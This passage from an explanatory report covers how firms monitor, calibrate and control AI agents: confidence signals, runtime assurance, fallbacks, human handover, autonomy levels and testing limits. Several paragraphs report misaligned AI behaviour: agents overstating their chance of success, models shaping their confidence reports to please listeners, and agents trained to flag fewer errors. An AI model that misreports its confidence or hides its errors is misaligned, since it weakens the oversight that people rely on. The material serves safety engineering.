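4. For each new invoice, include every account that would score 0.85 or less, which means every account with at least 15 per cent confidence.

If the new invoice comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 invoices. There is therefore a 90 per cent chance that its score is among the lowest 90 and the set contains the right account. This holds even if the agent's confidence is unreliable, but the sets will then be larger and less useful. "Robots That Ask For Help" describes a robot planner, KnowNo, that acts alone when the set contains one action and asks a person for help when it contains several.

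The guarantee is an average over all cases. If half the sets contain a single account, and all the misses fall in that half, up to 20 per cent of the accounts that the agent assigns on its own could be wrong. Conformal risk control can address this by limiting the risk directly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) aims to find the threshold that keeps risk within a limit while the system answers as many questions as possible.

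The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases are equally likely to occur in any order. Drift violates this assumption. In the earlier example, a new accounting rule in April reclassified software from equipment to services. A cut-off calculated in March would still produce sets that included "equipment" but not "services" for most software invoices. Software makes up 30 per cent of the invoices, so the sets could miss the right answer about 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, yet look the same as before. An agent's own actions can also violate the assumption, because they change the situations it meets later.

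*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes this problem in a system that uses camera images to forecast whether a vehicle will stay on its track. In long forecasts, small errors accumulated until the predicted images no longer resembled the training data, and the risk estimates became unreliable. Adapting the safety model to the new images, without new labels, substantially reduced its false positives. That method responds to a change in the inputs, so it would not help with the accounting rule.

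### The Princeton results

In the Princeton stress tests, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. They chose this method because most customers of the leading models cannot see the models' internal signals. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks but not on GAIA's research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated airline customers' reactions may help an agent judge whether it has succeeded.

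On Princeton's public tracker, AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0 per cent, has an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence ranks tasks little better than chance. Its Brier score is 0.19 (shown on the tracker as 0.81, which is 1 minus the score). A fixed forecast of 80 per cent would have scored 0.16, so by this measure the agent's overall success rate predicted its results better than its own confidence ratings did. The agent with an AUROC of 0.75 does better than a fixed forecast, with a Brier score of 0.16 against 0.19.

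The low AUROC figures may partly reflect how the group counted ties. The formula in the paper gives ties no credit, which would put System A at 0 instead of 0.5 and System B at 0.76 instead of 0.875. An agent that often repeats the same round number would lose points this way. There are also few failures to rank on τ-bench, since an agent that is right on 80 per cent of its 26 tasks fails on only about five.

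Mistakes in the answer key can distort these measures too. An agent appears overconfident if it is confident in a right answer that the key marks as wrong. When the group removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, the confidence scores improved more than any other part of the reliability results.

### Ways to obtain a signal

Asking the agent is only one way to get a measure of its confidence:

| Signal | What it requires | Cost |
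|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | One more short answer |
| Agreement between runs | The model's text | Another full run for each comparison |
| Internal probe | Access to the network's internal signals, and labelled examples | Very little per task once trained |
| Outside check | A record, test or reviewer separate from the agent | Depends on the check |

A system's stated confidence is easy to obtain but often too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to three models and had a second copy of each model estimate the probability that the first had succeeded. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73 per cent, but the actual success rate was 35 per cent. The three models' estimates were also weak at separating successes from failures, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is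 chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five of its benchmarks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Asking for more detailed reports of uncertainty also slightly reduced average success across five models, from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent.

These tasks were harder than those in the Princeton tests, so the results need not conflict with the good calibration found there. A model whose confidence is about 80 per cent on every task looks well calibrated on tasks where it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and badly overconfident on tasks where it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. A firm therefore has to measure calibration on its own tasks.

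Agreement between runs can signal errors better than stated confidence. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), the stated confidence of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.52 on questions about tables, while agreement among five answers had an AUROC of 0.75. But agreement reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family to difficult science and mathematics questions. On 77 per cent of the science cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of its runs, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent less often, but when it was, only 36 per cent of its answers were wrong. Those models are old, but copies of Claude Opus 5.5 also repeated most of each other's errors in the Hanabi experiment.

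A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from the signals inside a network. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites experiments by Cacioli in which probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. This suggests the networks contained information about their errors that their stated confidence did not reflect. Lin and colleagues note that a probe needs little enough computation to run at every step of a long task. However, they found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can detect wrong actions in such a task.

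An outside check can be another model, a test or an independent record. Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the work was correct. This more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad work by about the same amount, so it did not help tell them apart. For Opus 4.5, confidence separated good work from bad better than before (AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64), though with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

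Using models from different companies did not solve the problem. Before the work began, all three models predicted whether each task would succeed. They agreed on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. The reviewers in these experiments could read the code but not run it. A check that uses information from outside the model, such as running the program or comparing the ledger with the bank balance, can catch errors that every model would overlook.

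A count of steps can predict failure better than the agent's own forecast. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small recent model, household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Its forecasts of success had an AUROC of 0.53, while a formula using only the number of steps so far reached 0.76, because failing runs tended to go on longer. On short research questions, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked the runs better than the step count, which was no better than chance. A tester should compare any confidence signal with a simple alternative, such as the step count, that uses only information available while the agent is still working.

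### Warnings that come too late

A rating given after a task, as in the Princeton tests, can help someone find a mistake, but it cannot stop a refund that the agent has already paid. To prevent the loss, a firm needs the warning before the irreversible step. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures at least as well as those made afterwards. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 0.64 before and 0.55 after for Opus 4.5, though neither difference was statistically significant. Seeing a plausible solution may have raised the later estimates without providing much useful evidence.

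In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B typically made its first error about a third of the way through a run, and its average confidence in that action was 86 per cent. In 60 per cent of the runs with an error, it later got back to where it had been before the mistake. Only 10 per cent of those runs succeeded, because the error and recovery had used too many of the 50 steps.

The forecasts also became more misleading during the run. Over the first ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates of its chance of success were 12 percentage points too low on average, and over the last ten they were 42 points too high. Averaging over the whole run would partly cancel these errors, so the tester should measure calibration separately at early and late steps.

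Multiplying the confidence in each step does not give a reliable forecast for the whole task. Lin and colleagues give the example of a task with two steps that each succeed half the time, so 50 per cent confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives a forecast of 25 per cent. But if both steps depend on the same coin toss, the task succeeds 50 per cent of the time when both need heads, and never when one needs heads and the other needs tails.

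### Alarms that people ignore

People stop responding to an alarm that goes off too often. Kaddour and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 for confidence estimates at several points during each task and found that its confidence fell in 97 per cent of tasks. It fell about as much in tasks that succeeded as in tasks that failed. A firm that treated falling confidence as an alarm would have had to investigate nearly every task.

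Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct tasks. If an agent makes 200 errors in 1,000 tasks, the detector raises 180 real alarms and 80 false ones. If a better agent makes only 20 errors in 1,000 tasks, the same detector raises 18 real alarms and 98 false ones, so about five alarms in six are false. AUROC would not reveal this difference, because it does not depend on how common errors are. The tester should therefore also report how many alarms to expect in a normal day's work and what share of them will be real.

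Rabanser and colleagues write that the threshold for alarms is hard to set because a low one wears down people's trust and leaves the agent little room to work alone, while a high one lets harmful actions through. They suggest varying the threshold with the importance of the task and whether the action is reversible. An invoice agent could then ask for help at the slightest doubt about a new bank account, but only at serious doubt about which folder to use.

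### Training that rewards reassurance

Training can make a model's reports more reassuring without making its work more accurate. Developers often train models on human ratings of answers, and Lin and colleagues review evidence that this can make stated confidence less reliable and too high. They also cite evidence that models adjust what they report to what the listener seems to want. A firm could cause the same problem by rewarding an agent for finishing tasks without raising a flag, since the agent would get more reward by flagging less, even if it made as many errors.

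Rewarding a low Brier score gives a better incentive, because the agent gets its best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70 per cent, stating 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), while stating 95 per cent gives about 0.27. However, this training requires tasks with known answers, and the agent may still give poor estimates on other kinds of work. The firm should keep some tasks out of training and use them to measure calibration and discrimination again each time the supplier changes the model.

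## Preparing a fallback and a human takeover

A warning prevents harm only if the firm has prepared a response. A system in trouble can continue with reduced service, switch to a simpler controller, stop in a safe state, undo what it has done, or hand over to a person. Any of these can make matters worse in the wrong conditions, so the firm should test the fallback as carefully as it tests the agent.

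### Continuing with reduced service

Reduced service works when a fault leaves part of the job intact and the designers know which part. For example, an invoice agent that has lost its supplier database can still pay the suppliers it paid last week. But if the database began returning wrong bank details two weeks before it went down, the agent should not pay those suppliers.

A system that keeps running despite a fault can also hide the fault as it grows. Drawing on 18 aviation incidents and accidents, Woods (2025) reports in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* that an automated system that compensates for another's fault can bring an aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew finds it even harder to recover. For example, as ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot might hold the plane level by pushing harder and harder on the controls. The flight seems normal until the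 autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, and the pilots take over a plane that is already starting to roll. A reduced mode should therefore show people that it is active and how much margin is left.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona. The plane dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the plane was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a system as it operates and a backup controller steps in when necessary. The main controller can be a person, as it was here, or a neural network that nobody can prove safe.

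The Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, has three parts: an advanced controller, a baseline controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. The advanced controller performs well but has no proof of safety. Engineers have verified the decision module and the baseline controller, which is usually simpler than the advanced one.

Engineers first work out which states of the system are safe enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and as recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not crashed, but it is not recoverable because the car can no longer stop in time.

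The system then repeats these steps, often many times a second:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out which states the system could reach before the next check.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, the action goes ahead.
4. If any of them is not, the baseline controller takes over.
5. When the system is safely back among the recoverable states, the decision module can return control to the advanced controller.

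Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and its baseline controller simply brakes, losing 5 metres per second of speed every second. From 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop. But the decision module checks only every tenth of a second, and in that time the advanced controller could accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. The car would then cover 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The baseline controller therefore has to take over when the wall is still about 43 metres away:

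Switching distance = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b

Here v is the speed, t the time between checks, a the greatest acceleration and b the braking rate.

This design suits learned systems because the proof covers only the baseline controller and the decision module. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the proof does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. They add that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

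The hard part is working out which states are recoverable. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that an estimate that includes too many states is unsafe, while one that includes too few makes the system switch to the fallback too early and perform worse. They calculate safe regions in advance for different conditions and combine the relevant ones during operation. In a test on a wheeled robot following a path under a learned controller, the design kept the robot safe, and each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

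Sometimes even the baseline controller is too complex to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with checks during operation. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The checks add computation at the moment of decision, and Jäger and colleagues warn that small onboard computers may not finish such checks in time.

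A Simplex guarantee also depends on the model behind it. If ice cuts the car's braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop, and a switch at 43 metres comes too late. A shared fault can disable the backup too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes an operating system fault that crashes the safety controller or the decision module. The CrowdStrike update would have stopped any backup program that ran on the same Windows computer. A backup can also cause an accident. If a sensor reports a wall that is not there, the car brakes hard on a busy road and the driver behind may hit it.

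The design transfers only partly to office work. A simple program can check that an agent's payments stay below a daily limit and go to known accounts, and it can take over by paying only invoices that match a purchase order. But it has no formula for checking whether an invoice is genuine, so it can guarantee a maximum loss but can't guarantee that the payments are correct.

### Stopping in a safe state

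SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not finish its trip. Some risk remains, since a lorry can still hit a car stopped on the hard shoulder.

The levels differ in who has to bring the car to that condition. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the system drives without human intervention within a set area or set conditions, and it is supposed to manage its own failures and stop safely.

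Stopping works as a fallback if the parts of the system that still function can bring it to a state in which doing nothing is safe. A plane has no such state in mid-air, so the F-16's backup pulled up instead. An invoice agent can stop safely after it has both sent a payment and recorded it, so that no later run repeats the payment.

A car may also need help to stop safely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports how seven self-driving car companies answered the office's questions. Several said their cars often respond to a lost or slow connection with a remote operator by seeking a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. Markey's staff object that this assumes the car can get there without the operator's guidance. If it can't, the car may stop in a junction and block traffic.

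### Undoing the damage

The firm can easily undo an action if the action changed only the firm's own records, the earlier version still exists, and nobody has yet relied on the new one. For example, it can move an invoice back to the right account. Reversing a payment is usually harder because the firm has to ask the recipient for the money. A delay can make more actions reversible. If every payment waits an hour before it leaves the bank, a clerk can cancel it during that hour, and the only drawback is that correct payments arrive an hour later.

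Restoring an earlier state can do damage if other things have changed since. Suppose the agent makes an error on Tuesday morning and a clerk corrects 40 unrelated records that afternoon. If the firm restores Monday's copy to remove the agent's error, it also loses the clerk's corrections. Knight Capital's attempted repair failed in a similar way, because staff restored the old code while incoming orders still carried the marker that triggered it. To undo the change safely, they would have had to stop or alter the orders as well. A firm should rehearse a rollback on a copy of its systems and feed that copy the kinds of new inputs that will arrive afterwards.

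### Handing over to a person

A handover needs someone who is available, understands the situation and has time to act, but that person can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out. There was no crash. According to the NTSB, five other vehicles also passed the bus, so some human drivers at the scene failed to stop too.

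The car was right to stop, and the human fallback led it to break the law. All seven companies later assured Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but this car had followed such advice. One precaution is to require stronger evidence for a risky action than for a cautious one. For example, a single assistant could tell a car to stay put, but an instruction to pass a possible school bus could require a second opinion. The second assistant would have to look at the video without seeing the first answer, because otherwise they might repeat it.

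### Whether automation makes people worse at taking over

Someone who takes over from a reliable system may have spent weeks with little to do. Air traffic controllers can lose track of traffic on a quiet shift even without automation, and a system that does the work for them could make this worse. Researchers suspect that more automation improves performance while it works but causes a larger drop when it fails. Because a taller tree falls harder, they call this the lumberjack effect.

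In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch, Wickens and others combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked the results within each experiment and used a correlation called Kendall's tau to measure how closely they followed the degree of automation. A tau of 1 means that results always improved with more automation, −1 that they always got worse, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern.

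| Effect of more automation on | Average tau | Experiments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.509 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.337 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.294 | 11 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The drawbacks were concentrated at the point where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that point, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though the second figure seems to come from only two of the six. For the invoice firm, that point falls between an agent that lists suspicious invoices and one that decides which invoices to pay. The drawbacks probably arise there because people remember more about the situation when they choose actions themselves.

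*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with a simulated robot arm that shows how this can happen. One group of volunteers steered the arm by hand, another followed a guidance line on the screen, and a third supervised an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly for six trials, and the autopilot gave the best results. On the seventh, wrong coordinates directed the arm into a table, and performance suffered most with the autopilot. The guidance line had helped in the earlier trials and did little harm when it failed.

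*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenges the general claim. It reports an experiment in which licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the crews did not handle failures worse. The same researchers had already criticised the meta-analysis, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, for relying mostly on students doing laboratory tasks. They noted that only four of its 18 experiments used other participants, and that those four gave little sign of the trade-off.

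Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear experiment did not test the effect properly. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automation that guided crews through procedures never did, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. The awareness test had operators identify which measurements were important, not report their current values. The experiment included no measure of routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them less involved.

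The reply is convincing about the experiment but does not fix the weakness in the original evidence. Results from crews whose automation kept working offer little reassurance to a firm that hands work back to clerks when its agent fails. The firm also cannot assume that experienced clerks will react like students who have practised for a few hours. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is open for complex work.

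Better displays may help people cope when an automated aid fails. Wickens describes a test with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. They used an aid that recommended how to keep two aircraft apart, and its first bad recommendation sent one of the two towards a third aircraft. Half of the participants also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, and their performance dropped much less than the others' at that first failure. The invoice firm could likewise show clerks the original invoice and the supplier's record beside the agent's proposed payment.

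The firm can test the handover by making the agent fail on an ordinary shift, with dummy payments and no warning. It should record how long the clerks take to notice, how long they take to resume the work, and how many mistakes they make. The first test is the most informative because the clerks will be watching for failures afterwards. If they need ten minutes to take over from an agent that makes 100 payments an hour, about 17 more payments will go out before they do, unless the alarm also suspends payments. The firm could also have clerks process some invoices by hand every week to stay in practice.

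### When every agent needs help at once

A handover process that works for one agent can fail when many agents need help at once. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents and each asks for help once every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour. Ten staff who can each handle 12 requests an hour can keep up, because together they can handle 120. Then a shared disturbance, such as a change in a database that all the agents use, makes each agent ask once an hour. The staff now receive 1,000 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 880 an hour.

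That growth continues if agents set each doubtful case aside and carry on with other work. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the stopped agents send no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly. After t hours it contains about 880 × (1 − e⁻ᵗ) agents:

| Hours since the disturbance began | Cases waiting, if agents carry on | Agents stopped, if each waits for an answer |
|---|---|---|
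| 1 | 880 | 556 |
| 2 | 1,760 | 761 |
| 4 | 3,520 | 864 |

The second design has a shorter queue only because most of the agents have stopped working. Each agent is behaving sensibly, since asking for help is better than guessing. Neither a test of a single agent nor the average number of requests in a normal month would reveal the problem.

To answer 1,000 requests an hour, the firm would need 84 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. When many agents ask about the same fault, one person can answer for all of them, for example by telling every agent to hold payments until the database is back. Staff can deal with the most harmful cases first. The firm can also withdraw some agents as soon as requests start to rise. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has enough capacity. All seven self-driving car companies refused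 to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross and waits for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road.

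Waymo's later filing to the state regulator (2026) gives the timing. The first lights went out at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest by hand. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark lights.

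So the average outcome was good, but a few failures were serious. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulator's conference in January, Waymo's representative described a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders.

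Waymo's line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars be removed. One power cut thus affected the traffic lights, Waymo's facilities and both of its channels for human help.

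Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, since the cars coped with dark traffic lights for hours and the trouble grew when the remote assistants could not keep up with requests. But the software determined when a car needed to ask for help, so the operational and software causes are hard to separate. The number of assistants on duty that evening is not public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that by February about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

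Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes are sensible, but they address only one kind of disturbance. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, the company paused its service in the city after several cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A rule that withdraws cars from an area once a certain number have stopped there would apply to floods and fireworks as well as power cuts, because nobody would need to have foreseen the cause.

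## Setting the level of autonomy

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that can handle refunds. The shop has tested it under stress, measured how well it flags its own errors and rehearsed the fallback. Someone now has to decide what the agent may do without asking. It may be fit for some actions and unfit for others, so the decision starts with a list:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Harm from one bad error |
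|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No, if the agent shows it to the wrong person | A customer's private details leak |
| Draft a refund for a clerk | Yes, by deleting the draft | A few minutes of a clerk's time |
| Refund up to $50 to the original card after a 24-hour hold | Yes, during the hold | $50 |
| Refund any sum to the original card at once | Only if the customer or the bank cooperates | $2,000 |
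| Refund to a new bank account | Almost never | $2,000, probably to a thief |
| Refuse a refund | Yes, if the customer complains | A customer loses money the shop owes |

A wrong refusal is easy to overlook because it costs the shop nothing that day, and a customer who gives up may never appear in its error records.

From this list the shop defines four autonomy levels:

1. Read only: the agent looks up orders and policies for a clerk.
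2. Propose: it drafts every decision, and a clerk approves or changes it.
3. Act below a sum, with undo: it pays refunds of up to $50 after the hold, and clerks decide everything else, including refusals.
4. Act unattended: it pays or refuses any refund at once, day or night.

No level lets the agent pay into a new bank account.

### What each level is worth

On a typical day the agent would approve 400 refunds of $50 or less, averaging $25, and 100 larger ones, averaging $200. About 3 per cent of its approvals are wrong. It flags two-thirds of those errors, along with some correct refunds. A clerk's review costs $2. Even if clerks at level 2 caught every error, level 3 would be worth having:

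| Change | Reviews saved | Reviews of flagged refunds | Errors nobody flags | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From level 2 to level 3 | $800 | $40 (20 refunds) | $100 (4 at $25) | $660 |
| From level 3 to level 4 | $200 | $10 (5 refunds) | $200 (1 at $200) | −$10 |

All of the gain comes from small refunds, because they are numerous and a mistake in one is cheap. The shop has no financial reason to want level 4, even before considering whether the agent is safe enough. A firm that aims only for full automation could miss this and spend months trying to qualify an agent for the least valuable part of the job.

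### Letting the weakest result set the limit

The shop sets a requirement for each part of the failure profile and compares it with the agent's test results:

| Part | Needed for level 3 | Needed for level 4 | Result | Level supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 90% right when 15% of order look-ups fail | 90% right when 25% fail | 93% right when 25% fail | 4 |
| Visibility | Flags half of its errors | Flags 90% | Flagged 80 of 120 | 3 |
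| Severity | No error can cost more than $50 | At most one wrong refund above $500 a year | A $50 limit works; no wrong refund above $500 in 3,000 trials | 3 |
| Recovery | Clerks can cancel 90% of wrong refunds during the hold | The shop can recover 90% after payment | 49 of 50 cancelled; 20 of 50 recovered | 3 |
| Dependence | An alarm sounds before one cause produces 10 wrong refunds | The same | 140 wrong refunds after a change in the returns policy, with no alarm | 2 |

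The average of the last column is 3, but the shop should stay at level 2. Good recovery does not compensate for missing alarms, because clerks can cancel a wrong refund only if they know about it. The weakest result also shows what to repair. The agent can move to level 3 if the shop adds an alarm that suspends payments when many refunds cite the same exception, and a new test confirms that the alarm works.

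Some composite scores penalise weak results but can still be high when one ability is weak. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes autonomy levels with a minimum for each of several abilities, together with an overall score based on a geometric mean. An agent that scored 0.95 on four equally weighted parts and 0.40 on the fifth would still have a geometric mean of 0.80. The separate minimums, rather than the overall score, would stop it from reaching a higher level. Chojecki demonstrates the scale only on synthetic examples.

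When the weakest result decides, each added requirement makes a suitable agent more likely to fail by bad luck. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 59 per cent of the time. The shop should therefore keep the list short and leave out any requirement that does not correspond to a real loss. It can also plan in advance to run more trials on any part where the result is close.

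### How many clean trials a grant needs

The 3/n rule comes from a short calculation. If an agent makes a severe error on a fraction p of requests, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run is the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the shop can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. If errors do occur, it needs more trials to support the same claim:

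| Severe errors seen | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The trials must be independent and resemble real work. As in the stress tests, repeats of the same request add little, so 300 requests run ten times each may support a bound of only about 1 per cent. The count also applies only to the version tested. If engineers correct the agent after an error, they have to restart the count, because a correction can cause new errors elsewhere.

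Requiring a clean run rejects many agents that meet the required error rate. An agent with a true severe-error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the maximum the shop allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a severe error. Even an agent with a tenth of the allowed rate fails about a quarter of the time. A longer test that tolerates a few errors rejects fewer good agents, but it costs more.

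### Why testing cannot establish very rare failures

The agent would approve 36,500 refunds above $500 in a year, and Level 4 allows at most one of them to be wrong. To support the claim that the agent meets this limit, the shop would need about 110,000 trials without an error. Collecting them from real work at 100 a day would take three years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the underlying model long before then.

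Safety-critical software has a far more extreme version of the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of fewer than one failure in a billion hours prompted the classic paper on the subject. By the 3/n rule, a program would have to run for three billion hours without failing to show that it meets such a requirement, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy or 340 years with a thousand copies running together.

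The original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also describes the difficulty less formally. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By that reasoning, a month without failure is weak evidence that the program will run for a year without one.

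Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources of confidence. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as they fix faults, calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, or point to good development methods. They conclude that combining such evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours. A shop that wants at most one severe error in 36,500 refunds has a much easier target, which it can reach if it stops relying on the agent alone to prevent the error.

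### Caps, staged rollout and safety arguments

A spending cap limits the loss whatever the error rate, but it has to leave room for ordinary work. The shop's small refunds total about $10,000 a day, so a daily cap would have to be about $12,000, and a badly broken agent could lose all of that in a day. Limits tied to the shop's records are tighter. A simple payment program can refuse any refund that exceeds the price paid for the order or repeats an earlier refund.

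Such a program also reduces the number of trials the shop needs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a suitable design lets an assessor reach high confidence with less evidence. The idea, as in the Simplex architecture, is to pair a complex system with a much simpler one, which may have no faults at all. Suppose tests show that the agent tries to refund more than the price paid on fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, and engineers who have checked the payment program put the chance that it contains any relevant fault at 1 per cent. The chance that an excessive refund goes through is then at most:

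0.1% × 1% = 1 in 100,000

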